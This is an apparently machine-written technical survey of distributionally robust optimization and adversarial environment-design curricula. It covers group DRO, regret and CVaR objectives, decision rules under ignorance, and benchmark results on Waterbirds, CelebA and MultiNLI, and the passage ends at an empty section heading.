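# Distributionally Robust Optimization and Adversarial Training Curricula

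## The two-player game behind both methods

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a family of methods for making decisions when the probabilities of the outcomes are uncertain. The decision-maker specifies a set of plausible probability distributions and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them. In machine learning, the decision is a choice of model, and the loss measures the model's error. Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a closely related idea in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In UED, a second process keeps choosing the environments in which the agent trains, favoring those where the agent currently does badly. The resulting sequence of environments forms an adversarial curriculum.

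DRO is the older of the two. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must choose how much to stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named and formally defined environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, and introduced an algorithm for it called PAIRED.

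### What the average leaves out

Both methods address the same weakness of ordinary training. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so each kind of case counts only in proportion to its share of the training data, and cases that training doesn't cover don't count at all. A model can therefore fail in rare situations with almost no effect on its score.

Suppose 95% of the examples in a dataset belong to a common group and 5% to a rare one. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the common group and 1.0 on the rare group, so its average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.145 and its worst-group loss is 1.0. Model B has losses of 0.2 and 0.3, which give a higher average of 0.205 but a worst-group loss of only 0.3. Minimizing the average loss therefore favors A. Reducing A's rare-group loss to zero would lower its average by only 0.05, the same amount as reducing its common-group loss from 0.1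 to about 0.047.

Real datasets have this structure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe a task in which a model judges whether two sentences agree or contradict each other. In the training data, words such as "never" appear mostly in contradictions. A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction does well on average but badly on contradictory pairs without negation.

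*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a version of the same point for agents. The result assumes that rewards are scaled so that an agent's total in any environment lies between 0 and 1, and that training accepts any agent whose average total is within ε of the best possible. An agent that pursues a wrong goal everywhere can then be accepted if the environments that separate that goal from the intended one make up no more than a fraction ε of training.

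### The two objectives

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). For a model with parameters θ, a loss function ℓ and training examples z₁ to zₙ, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; z_i).$$

DRO replaces the single average with the largest expected loss over a set 𝒬 of distributions, the uncertainty set:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

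The operations research literature usually calls 𝒬 the ambiguity set. Its size determines how cautious the method is. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a set containing only the true distribution gives ordinary optimization of an expected value. If the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, the result is pure worst-case optimization, where only the worst outcome counts. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very general set can produce overly pessimistic models, optimized for distributions that will never occur.

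Group DRO sits between these extremes. It divides the data into m named groups with distributions P₁ to Pₘ and lets 𝒬 contain every mixture of them, with nonnegative weights q₁ to qₘ that sum to one. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

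In the example above, group DRO chooses model B. Ordinary training would also choose B if the rare group made up more than 12.5% of the data, the share at which the two models' averages are equal. Optimizing for the worst case can therefore give the same model as optimizing for a suitably reweighted average.

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a group is a level, meaning one fully specified environment such as a particular maze. Let J(π, λ) stand for the expected return of policy π on level λ. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards discounted. The simplest way to train across many levels is domain randomization, which draws them from a fixed distribution, often a uniform one, and maximizes the average return. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised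 Environment Design*, write the adversarial alternative as

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{y}\ \sum_{\lambda} y_{\lambda}\, s(\pi,\lambda),$$

where y is a probability distribution over levels and s is a score that is high when the policy does badly. If s is the negative return, this is the group DRO objective with levels in place of groups.

Both formulas describe a game between two players with opposite interests. The learner chooses a model or policy, and an adversary chooses the weights on groups or levels to make the learner's result worse. In DRO the adversary is often just a short calculation, which Kuhn and colleagues call "nature's subproblem". In environment design it can be a neural network. The natural solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Monette and colleagues note that the robustness guarantees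 of earlier environment design methods hold only if training reaches an equilibrium, which is not guaranteed when both players are neural networks.

| | Supervised learning | Environment design |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that carries a weight | Group, e.g. contradictory sentence pairs without negation | Level, e.g. one maze |
| Learner | Model | Policy |
| Quantity the learner lowers | Loss | Negative return |
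| Adversary's choice | Group weights | Distribution over levels |
| Limits on that choice | Uncertainty set | Level space |
| Training on a fixed average | ERM | Domain randomization |
| Training on the worst case | Group DRO | Minimax adversary |
| Gap to the best achievable | Excess risk | Regret |

### Regret and conditional value at risk

Raw loss is a poor guide to what a learner could still improve, because some groups and levels are hard for everyone. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the best achievable result. For a distribution P with expected loss R_P, Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define it as

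$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(\theta) = R_P(\theta) - \inf_{\theta'} R_P(\theta').$$

For a level, the corresponding quantity is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\lambda) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\lambda) - J(\pi,\lambda).$$

Minimax regret aims to make the largest regret over all distributions or levels as small as possible. This can change which group the adversary gives the most weight. Suppose the best possible loss is 0.05 on the common group but 0.25 on the rare one, where many labels are wrong. Model B, with losses of 0.2 and 0.3, then has a regret of 0.15 on the common group and 0.05 on the rare group. An adversary that maximizes regret would therefore put its weight on the common group, while one that maximizes loss would put it on the rare group.

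The definitions of regret differ slightly when several groups or levels are mixed. In supervised learning, the benchmark for a mixture is the one model that does best on the whole mixture, and that model may have to compromise between groups. An agent that can observe which level it is in doesn't have to compromise, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that its regret on a distribution of levels is the average of its regrets on the individual levels. In supervised learning, compromise can only make the benchmark easier to match, so the regret on a mixture never exceeds the largest regret on a single group.

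Computing regret requires knowing the best achievable result. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) call this computation intractable in all but the simplest reinforcement learning tasks, because it requires the optimal policy for every level. Environment design methods therefore estimate regret. PAIRED, for instance, compares the learner with a second agent.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) softens the worst case in another way. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, and it needs no named groups. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give two equivalent formulas for N examples:

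$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \sup_{q}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell(\theta;z_i)\ :\ q_i \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha N}\Big\} = \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(\ell(\theta;z_i)-\eta,\,0\big)\Big\}.$$

In the left-hand formula, the adversary gives each example a nonnegative weight, up to a cap, and the weights must sum to one. With 100 examples and α = 0.25, the cap is 0.04, so the adversary does best by spreading the weight evenly over the 25 examples with the highest loss. The right-hand formula replaces the adversary with a threshold η and sums only the part of each loss above η. This turns the problem into an ordinary minimization over θ and η together.

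For model A, if every example has its group's loss, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 1.0, the same as the worst-group loss. At α = 0.25, the tail also includes common examples, so the CVaR drops to 0.28. At α = 1, it equals the average loss, 0.145.

Rutherford and colleagues adapt CVaR to test trained agents across environments. They draw 10,000 random levels that are known to be solvable, run the agent for ten episodes on each, and keep the α% of levels with the lowest success rates. They then run the agent again on those levels and report the new average. They don't report the first average because ten episodes give a noisy estimate, so some levels are selected partly because the agent was unlucky on them, which makes that average too low.

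### Three rules for choosing without probabilities

An adversary needs a score, and the question of which score to use is much older than machine learning. In decision theory, a decision under ignorance is one made without knowing the probabilities of the possible states of the world. Milnor (1951) studied several criteria for such decisions axiomatically in *Games Against Nature*. Dennis and colleagues borrow his terminology and match three of the criteria to three ways of choosing levels.

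*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) illustrates the setting with an ice cream vendor who must place an order before knowing the weather. The table below gives the vendor's profit in dollars, followed by the figure each rule uses.

| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 250 |
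| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 100 | 200 |

Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats every state as equally likely and selects the option with the best average, here the medium order. Domain randomization with a uniform distribution applies this rule to levels. A standard objection is that the answer depends on how one divides up the states. If "hot" is split into "hot and dry" and "hot and humid", with the same profits in both, the large order has the best average (475 against 425), although nothing about the vendor's situation has changed. A uniform distribution over mazes also depends on how the designer describes a maze. Dennis and colleagues observe that obstacles placed at random are unlikely to line up into walls.

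Wald's maximin rule takes the action with the best minimum, again the medium order. Its counterpart is the minimax adversary, which always proposes the level with the lowest return. *COvolve* (2026), a system in which language models generate both policies and environments, gives the standard formulas: the adversary picks the level that minimizes J(π, λ), and the maximin policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda}\ J(\pi,\lambda).$$

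Dennis and colleagues give a small example of how maximin can choose badly. One policy scores 0 on both of two levels, and another scores 100 on the first level and −1 on the second. Maximin chooses the policy that never succeeds because its worst score is 0 rather than −1, even though no policy can succeed on the second level. In a maze, the minimax adversary can wall off the goal so that every policy fails equally.

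Savage's minimax regret rule chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, which for the vendor is the large order. In the two-level example, it chooses the policy that scores 100 and −1, because that policy's largest regret is 1 and the other's is 100. PAIRED approximates this rule. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that seeks high regret gains nothing by proposing one.

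Maximizing the average score can also select a policy that fails on some levels when minimax regret would select one that succeeds on all of them. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, a steady policy scores 75 on each of five levels, and any score of 75 or more counts as a success. Each of five rivals scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. Under the uniform distribution, each rival averages 80 and beats the steady policy. Under any other fixed distribution, the five rivals' averages still have a mean of 80, so at least one rival beats the steady policy. Minimax regret selects the steady policy because its largest regret is 25, while each rival's is 100. Dennis and colleagues prove more generally that if the gap between success and failure is larger than the spread of scores within either class, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret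 selects such a policy.

Minimax regret has its own weakness because it depends on the available alternatives. If the vendor had a fourth option, selling hot chocolate, that earned $450 in cold weather and nothing otherwise, the regret of the large order in cold weather would rise to $350. The rule would then switch to the medium order, even though the vendor still wouldn't sell hot chocolate. In training, the alternatives are the other models or policies that set the benchmark. A larger model class or a stronger reference agent can therefore change which cases have high regret even if the learner stays the same.

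Environment design can represent more decision rules than these. Dennis and colleagues prove that, in finite settings, almost any sensible ranking of policies amounts to maximizing expected return under some distribution of levels that depends on the policy. "Sensible" here means chiefly that the ranking never prefers a policy whose best outcome is worse than another policy's worst outcome. The framework is this general because the distribution can change with the policy; a fixed distribution cannot express even the preference for the steady policy above.

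### Where the two settings differ

DRO in machine learning usually reweights a fixed dataset. Agarwal and Zhang write each candidate distribution as the training distribution multiplied by a weight function. Reweighting can make an example count ten times as much, but it cannot add a kind of example that the dataset lacks, and putting a heavy weight on a group of 50 examples means training on the same 50 repeatedly. Some forms of DRO avoid this limit, particularly those that let the adversary shift data points a small distance. Environment design also avoids it, because a simulator can draw or build as many new levels as training requires.

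That freedom makes the adversary's task much harder. Sagawa and colleagues use four or six groups in their main experiments, so finding the worst one only requires comparing a few averages. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the adversary may place the agent, the goal and up to 50 obstacles on 169 free tiles. This allows too many mazes to check them all, so the worst one an adversary finds may be far from the worst that exists.

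Both approaches also assume that the feedback on rare cases is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent's reward is reliable in the unusual levels where the intended goal and the wrong one diverge. They compare this to the assumptions behind work on misleading correlations in supervised learning. The assumption deserves some suspicion in either setting, since designers are most likely to have specified the reward badly in unusual cases.

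The two methods differ most in what the learner gets from a hard case. A labeled example includes its answer, so even a completely wrong model learns which way to change. An agent, as Jiang stresses, has to produce its own data, and it discovers what is achievable only by exploring. If it never reaches the goal of a difficult maze, every attempt returns zero reward and gives no hint of a better route. Monette and colleagues accordingly warn that levels with high regret may not help the agent learn at all. The order of the levels therefore matters in environment design in a way that it does not in the DRO objective, which specifies only the final model and not how training should reach it.

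## Group DRO on birds, faces and sentence pairs

Much of the later work on group DRO in deep networks builds on the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. They used three datasets in which an irrelevant feature predicts the label for most examples, and tested trained models on the examples where that feature predicts the wrong label.

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds, the smallest dataset, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly but get every image in the last two groups wrong.

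CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the model classifies the hair in each as blond or dark. Only 1,387 of them show blond men, so a model can do well by treating a male face as evidence of dark hair. MultiNLI supplies the sentence pairs from the earlier example about the word "never". The model classifies each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The smallest group contains 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, those in which the second sentence contains a negation but still follows from the first.

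In all three datasets, a group is a combination of a label and a value of the misleading feature, which makes four groups for each image dataset and six for MultiNLI. The training algorithm requires each example's group, but the model doesn't receive the group as an input.

### One weight update by hand

The algorithm adjusts the group weights and the model in turn. It starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

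1. Pick a group at random, all with equal probability, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the loss on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, scaling the change by the group's weight.

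In practice each step uses a small batch of examples. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the weight update for all groups at once. With R̂_g for the training loss on group g, it is

$$q_g^{(t)} = \frac{q_g^{(t-1)}\exp\big(\eta\,\hat R_g(\theta^{(t-1)})\big)}{\sum_{h} q_h^{(t-1)}\exp\big(\eta\,\hat R_h(\theta^{(t-1)})\big)}.$$

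This rule is a form of exponentiated-gradient ascent. The adversary's payoff is the weighted sum of the group losses, so its gradient with respect to a group's weight is that group's loss. Multiplying by an exponential, instead of adding the gradient, keeps every weight positive.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups each start with a weight of 0.25 and η is 0.1, the value used in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The losses below are invented.

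| Group | Loss | exp(0.1 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.234 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 1.030 | 0.239 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.5 | 1.051 | 0.244 |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.0 | 1.221 | 0.283 |

One update moves little weight, but the updates accumulate, so the weights reflect the sum of each group's past losses and not just its latest one. If the losses stayed the same for 20 updates, the waterbirds on land would hold 90% of the weight. Normally the losses change, because the model improves on the group as its weight grows.

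An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and credit the gradual updates with fixing this. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the training time. They also prove that, after T steps, the average of the models visited has a worst-group loss within an amount proportional to 1/√T of the best achievable. The proof requires the loss to be a convex function of the parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped with no separate valleys). A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the guarantee is only suggestive for the experiments that follow.

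### When every training example fits

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, with ERM and with group DRO. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group of the test set, in percent.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
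| Strong penalty on large parameters | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, group DRO failed to improve on empirical risk minimization on CelebA. Both methods reached about 95% average test accuracy but only 41.1% on the worst group, which is worse than random guessing. Both models were almost perfect on every group in the training data.

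Group DRO fails when the model fits the training data perfectly. If every group's training loss is close to zero, so is the loss on every mixture of groups, and the adversary cannot raise it by shifting weight. The remaining errors are all on new examples, which don't enter the objective. For example, a large network can memorize 1,387 images of blond men without learning to recognize blond hair on men in general.

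Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO without further measures as no improvement over ERM. That fits the results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points ahead.

### Penalties, early stopping and group adjustments

The first fix is to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on the squared size of the parameters (the ℓ₂ penalty) from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Alternatively, they stopped training early, after one pass through the data for the image tasks and three for MultiNLI. Either change more than doubled group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Of the two, only early stopping helped on MultiNLI.

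The same restrictions made ERM much less accurate on the rare image groups. A network that can no longer fit every training example must make some errors, and minimizing the average loss concentrates them in the groups with few examples. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Limiting the network's fit creates a trade-off between groups, and the adversary has no influence without one.

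Small groups still generalize less well than large ones. In the penalized Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group but by only 1.0 in the largest. The second repair is to allow for this in advance, by adding a term to each group's loss that shrinks with the group's size n_g:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{\hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

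With C = 2, the adjustment is 2/√56 ≈ 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 2/√3498 ≈ 0.03 for the landbirds on land. The adversary therefore keeps shifting weight to the smaller group until its training loss is about 0.23 below the larger group's. The same adjustments would have no effect in ERM, because adding a constant to the average loss doesn't change which model minimizes it.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Accuracy across the Waterbirds groups was balanced at C = 2, but C = 4 was too large, raising accuracy on small groups, such as waterbirds on land, and lowering it on large ones, such as landbirds on land. The formula doesn't specify C, so the designer has to tune it on validation data. This was easier than usual for Waterbirds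 because Sagawa and colleagues had built a validation set with each kind of bird spread evenly over the two backgrounds. They warn that a validation set as skewed as the training set would make tuning harder and noisier.

Group DRO can still help when the groups are somewhat wrong. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is closely related to the attribute it replaced, so the test doesn't cover cases where the designer overlooks the misleading feature altogether.

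### Can fixed weights do the same job?

A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight, the inverse of its frequency. Sagawa and colleagues implemented this by sampling every group equally often. After tuning all the methods over the same range of penalties and stopping times, they got worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far below group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. But on MultiNLI, inverse-frequency weighting reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. The shortfall against ERM is about one standard deviation, so it may be due to chance, but the gap to group DRO is not. A group's size doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights gave the rare group too much emphasis and the others too little.

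Better fixed weights might still exist, and Sagawa and colleagues prove that they do if the loss is convex in the parameters and the sets of models and distributions are convex and compact. Under these conditions, the uncertainty set contains a distribution Q* for which the group DRO solution is one of the minimizers of the expected loss. The proof relies on the game between model and adversary having an equilibrium, where Q* is the adversary's choice.

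In a small example, the model has one parameter θ, with a loss of θ² on the first group and 4(1−θ)² on the second. The worst-group loss is smallest where the two losses are equal, at θ = 2/3, where each is 0.44. Weighting the groups equally gives θ = 0.8 and a worst-group loss of 0.64. Weights of 2/3 on the first group and 1/3 on the second give θ = 2/3. The correct weights depend on how steeply each group's loss changes at the solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

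Without convexity, there may be no example weights for which minimizing the weighted average loss gives the DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two training examples in which the model with the lowest worst-case loss has a loss of 0.6 on both. Minimizing any weighted average instead gives one of two other models, each with a loss of 1.0 on a different example. If each of these has zero loss on its better example, at least one has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, because one of the two examples must carry at most half the weight, while the first model's weighted loss is 0.6 whatever the weights.

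Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, show that the obstacle disappears for a sufficiently flexible class of models. If the class contains every bounded function and the loss is convex in the model's predictions, as standard losses are, then training on one fixed mixture of the groups solves group DRO. The loss need not be convex in the model's parameters. The mixture to use is the one for which the lowest achievable loss is highest. The result doesn't apply to the counterexample only because its class of models is too small. With a loss of this kind, averaging the predictions of the two lopsided models would give a loss of at most 0.5 on each example, but no model in the class makes those averaged predictions.

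Thudi and Maddison find the mixture by training one model per group and using the models to adjust the mixture weights by gradient ascent. On tabular data whose labels differed moderately between groups, this improved the test accuracy of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, by 2.3 to 5.9% relative to balancing the groups. The guarantee requires a nearly optimal fit, which is unlikely with 56 images. The mixture can also favor groups whose labels are merely noisy, a weakness of loss-based objectives. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) avoid this weakness in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* by using an objective equivalent to regret under squared loss.

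### Why reweighting can end where ERM does

These results concern the best model for each objective. Zhai and colleagues instead study the model that gradient descent reaches, and prove that under certain conditions the example weights do not affect it. Their analysis covers any method that minimizes a weighted average of the example losses, even if the weights change at every step, which includes both group DRO and inverse-frequency weighting.

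The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. With weights q_i and learning rate γ, each step of gradient descent is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\big(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle - y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

Every step adds some multiple of each input x_i to the parameters. The example weights change only these multiples, so the total movement from the starting point is always a linear combination of the n inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all n labels, so any weighting that drives the training loss to zero ends at the same parameters as ERM. Giving an example a higher weight only makes the model fit it sooner.

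Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, inverse-frequency weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The proof extends to very wide neural networks trained with squared loss, where the difference from ERM shrinks toward zero as the width grows. For linear classifiers with the usual logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier however the examples are weighted. The max-margin classifier keeps the nearest training example as far from the decision boundary as possible.

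A penalty on the parameters changes the outcome only if it makes the training fit noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a wide network's final training loss is below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most order √ε. In the six-digit experiment, the three methods still agreed at a penalty of 0.1 but separated at 10. This helps explain why group DRO needed such strong penalties on CelebA. Training accuracy can still remain high, as on Waterbirds, where the penalized group DRO model classified 99.1% of the training images correctly.

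The theorems assume unlimited training and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models, a limit that ordinary networks may not reach. On Waterbirds, group DRO was still 17 points ahead of ERM on the worst group after 300 passes through the data, so the two methods had not learned the same model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on easy tasks, but they cite large comparisons on real applications in which methods like group DRO did not significantly beat ERM even with early stopping.

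*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) restates the result and lists several ways around it. These include large penalties, early stopping, and a loss that falls off more slowly than the logistic loss for confidently correct predictions. With such a loss, the weights kept affecting the direction of the parameters in the six-digit experiment. Another option is to add or delete training examples. Deleting an example differs from giving it a small weight because the proof requires every weight to stay above zero.

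### Balancing the groups by discarding data

Deleting examples to balance the groups works well. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with two simple ways of balancing groups: sampling each group equally often, and cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, the second method leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which the model must recognize toxic online comments. The worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

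| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Cutting to equal size | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO clearly beat the two balancing methods only on MultiNLI, by 8.4 points. On the other datasets it differed from them by no more than the variation between runs, and cutting the groups to equal size made training about seven times faster. Equal sampling didn't fall below ERM on MultiNLI this time, which suggests that the earlier shortfall depended on the training settings.

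ERM scores higher in this table than in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, where it reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, varying the learning rate and batch size as well as the penalty, and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Much of group DRO's original lead on the image tasks therefore seems to have come from a weak ERM baseline.

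This way of choosing a model requires group labels for the validation data. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 points for subsampling to equal size. They conclude that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding most of the data can lower the worst-group error of max-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. The classifier's boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a large group tends to have more of them than a small one. Cutting the groups to equal size removes the large group's advantage.

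Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022, keeps the network that ERM produces and refits only the final layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. The idea is that ERM often learns the relevant features, such as the shape of a bird, but gives them too little weight in the final prediction.

### Drawing new examples on demand

All of these methods work with a fixed set of examples. In *On-Demand Sampling*, which won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) consider a learner that can choose which group to draw its next example from. They ask how many examples it needs in total to bring its worst-group loss on new data within ε of the best possible.

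With a finite set H of models, a single group takes on the order of log|H|/ε² examples. For n groups and a failure probability of δ, the previous best bound for a learner that draws all its data in one batch, and the bound that Haghtalab and colleagues prove for drawing on demand, are of order

$$\frac{n\log|H| + n\log(n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\log|H| + n\log(n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

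The number of groups multiplies log|H| in the first expression but only adds to it in the second. With log|H| = 1,000, ten groups and δ = 0.05, the numerators are about 10,053 and 1,053, ignoring constant factors. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better.

The algorithm needs fewer new examples because it reuses the ones that determine the adversary's weights. At each step, it draws one new example from the adversary's current mixture of groups to update the model. Updating the weights requires measuring how the model does on every group, which takes n examples. These examples remain usable as the model and the weights change, so the algorithm keeps them for n steps before replacing them. It therefore draws an average of two new examples per step, however many groups there are.

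*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) points out that fixing each group's share of the data in advance is wasteful, because nobody yet knows which groups are hard. Adjusting the shares along the way reduces this waste, but collecting data in stages is slower than collecting it all at once. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) study how many rounds of data collection the saving requires. When some model is perfect on all k groups, they find that about log k rounds are enough for the full saving and three rounds achieve a large part of it.

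One of their constructions shows why. With 100 groups, for example, one might take 10,000 examples to learn, ten take 1,000 each and the other 89 take 100 each, but the learner doesn't know which is which. In a single round, it has to draw 10,000 from every group, a million in all. In three rounds, it can draw 100 from every group, then 1,000 from each of the 11 it hasn't yet learned, and then 10,000 from the last one, for a total of 31,000. With two rounds, it has to skip one of these stages, and the total is at least 110,000. If no model is perfect on every group, the known methods need more rounds, up to roughly the square root of the number of groups.

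Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also adapted their algorithm to the three datasets of Sagawa and colleagues. Their version draws training examples from each group in proportion to its current weight, whereas group DRO draws equally from all groups and multiplies the losses by the weights. Under standard training, their version reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on CelebA and 86.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 41.7% and 76.9% in their rerun of group DRO. On MultiNLI with early stopping, however, it reached only 43.1%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO.

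The algorithm in these tests only redraws old examples. On average, drawing an example more often has the same effect as giving it a higher weight, so the analysis by Zhai and colleagues suggests that the advantage on CelebA would shrink with long enough training. The theoretical saving depends on fresh examples. The model cannot have memorized a new photograph of a waterbird on land, so the loss on it measures how well the model generalizes to that group, and training on it adds information that the original 56 images lack.

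## DRO without named groups: divergence balls and outliers

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and many datasets have none. A company that trains a speech recognizer on its users' recordings rarely knows their accents, and may not know which accents the recognizer will handle poorly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposed a form of DRO for this situation. Its adversary may reweight individual examples, as long as the reweighted data stay close to the original. The designer only has to supply a lower limit on the share of the smallest group that needs protection.

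### Users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues studied models that companies repeatedly retrain on data from their own users. People who get poor results tend to leave, so the next training set contains fewer examples from their group, and the next model serves the group even worse.

This can happen even if all groups start equal. Suppose a model outputs a single number θ, half the users want −1 and the other half want +1, and the loss is the squared distance. ERM chooses θ = 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. After each round, a fraction exp(−loss) of each group stays, and equal numbers of new users join both groups. If one group gains a few extra users, θ moves toward the number that group wants, so its loss falls and the other group's loss rises. Near the balanced point, the imbalance grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, each round.

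In a simulated classification task with two groups, ERM's accuracy on the minority fell quickly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while DRO's stayed at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They had a thousand crowdworkers copy assigned tweets with the help of one of ten models, then used the workers' survey answers to simulate how the user base would change. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, but left the majority slightly worse off. The participants typed whichever dialect they received, so the test measures how well the models fit each dialect, not how its speakers would react.

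### One threshold in place of a million weights

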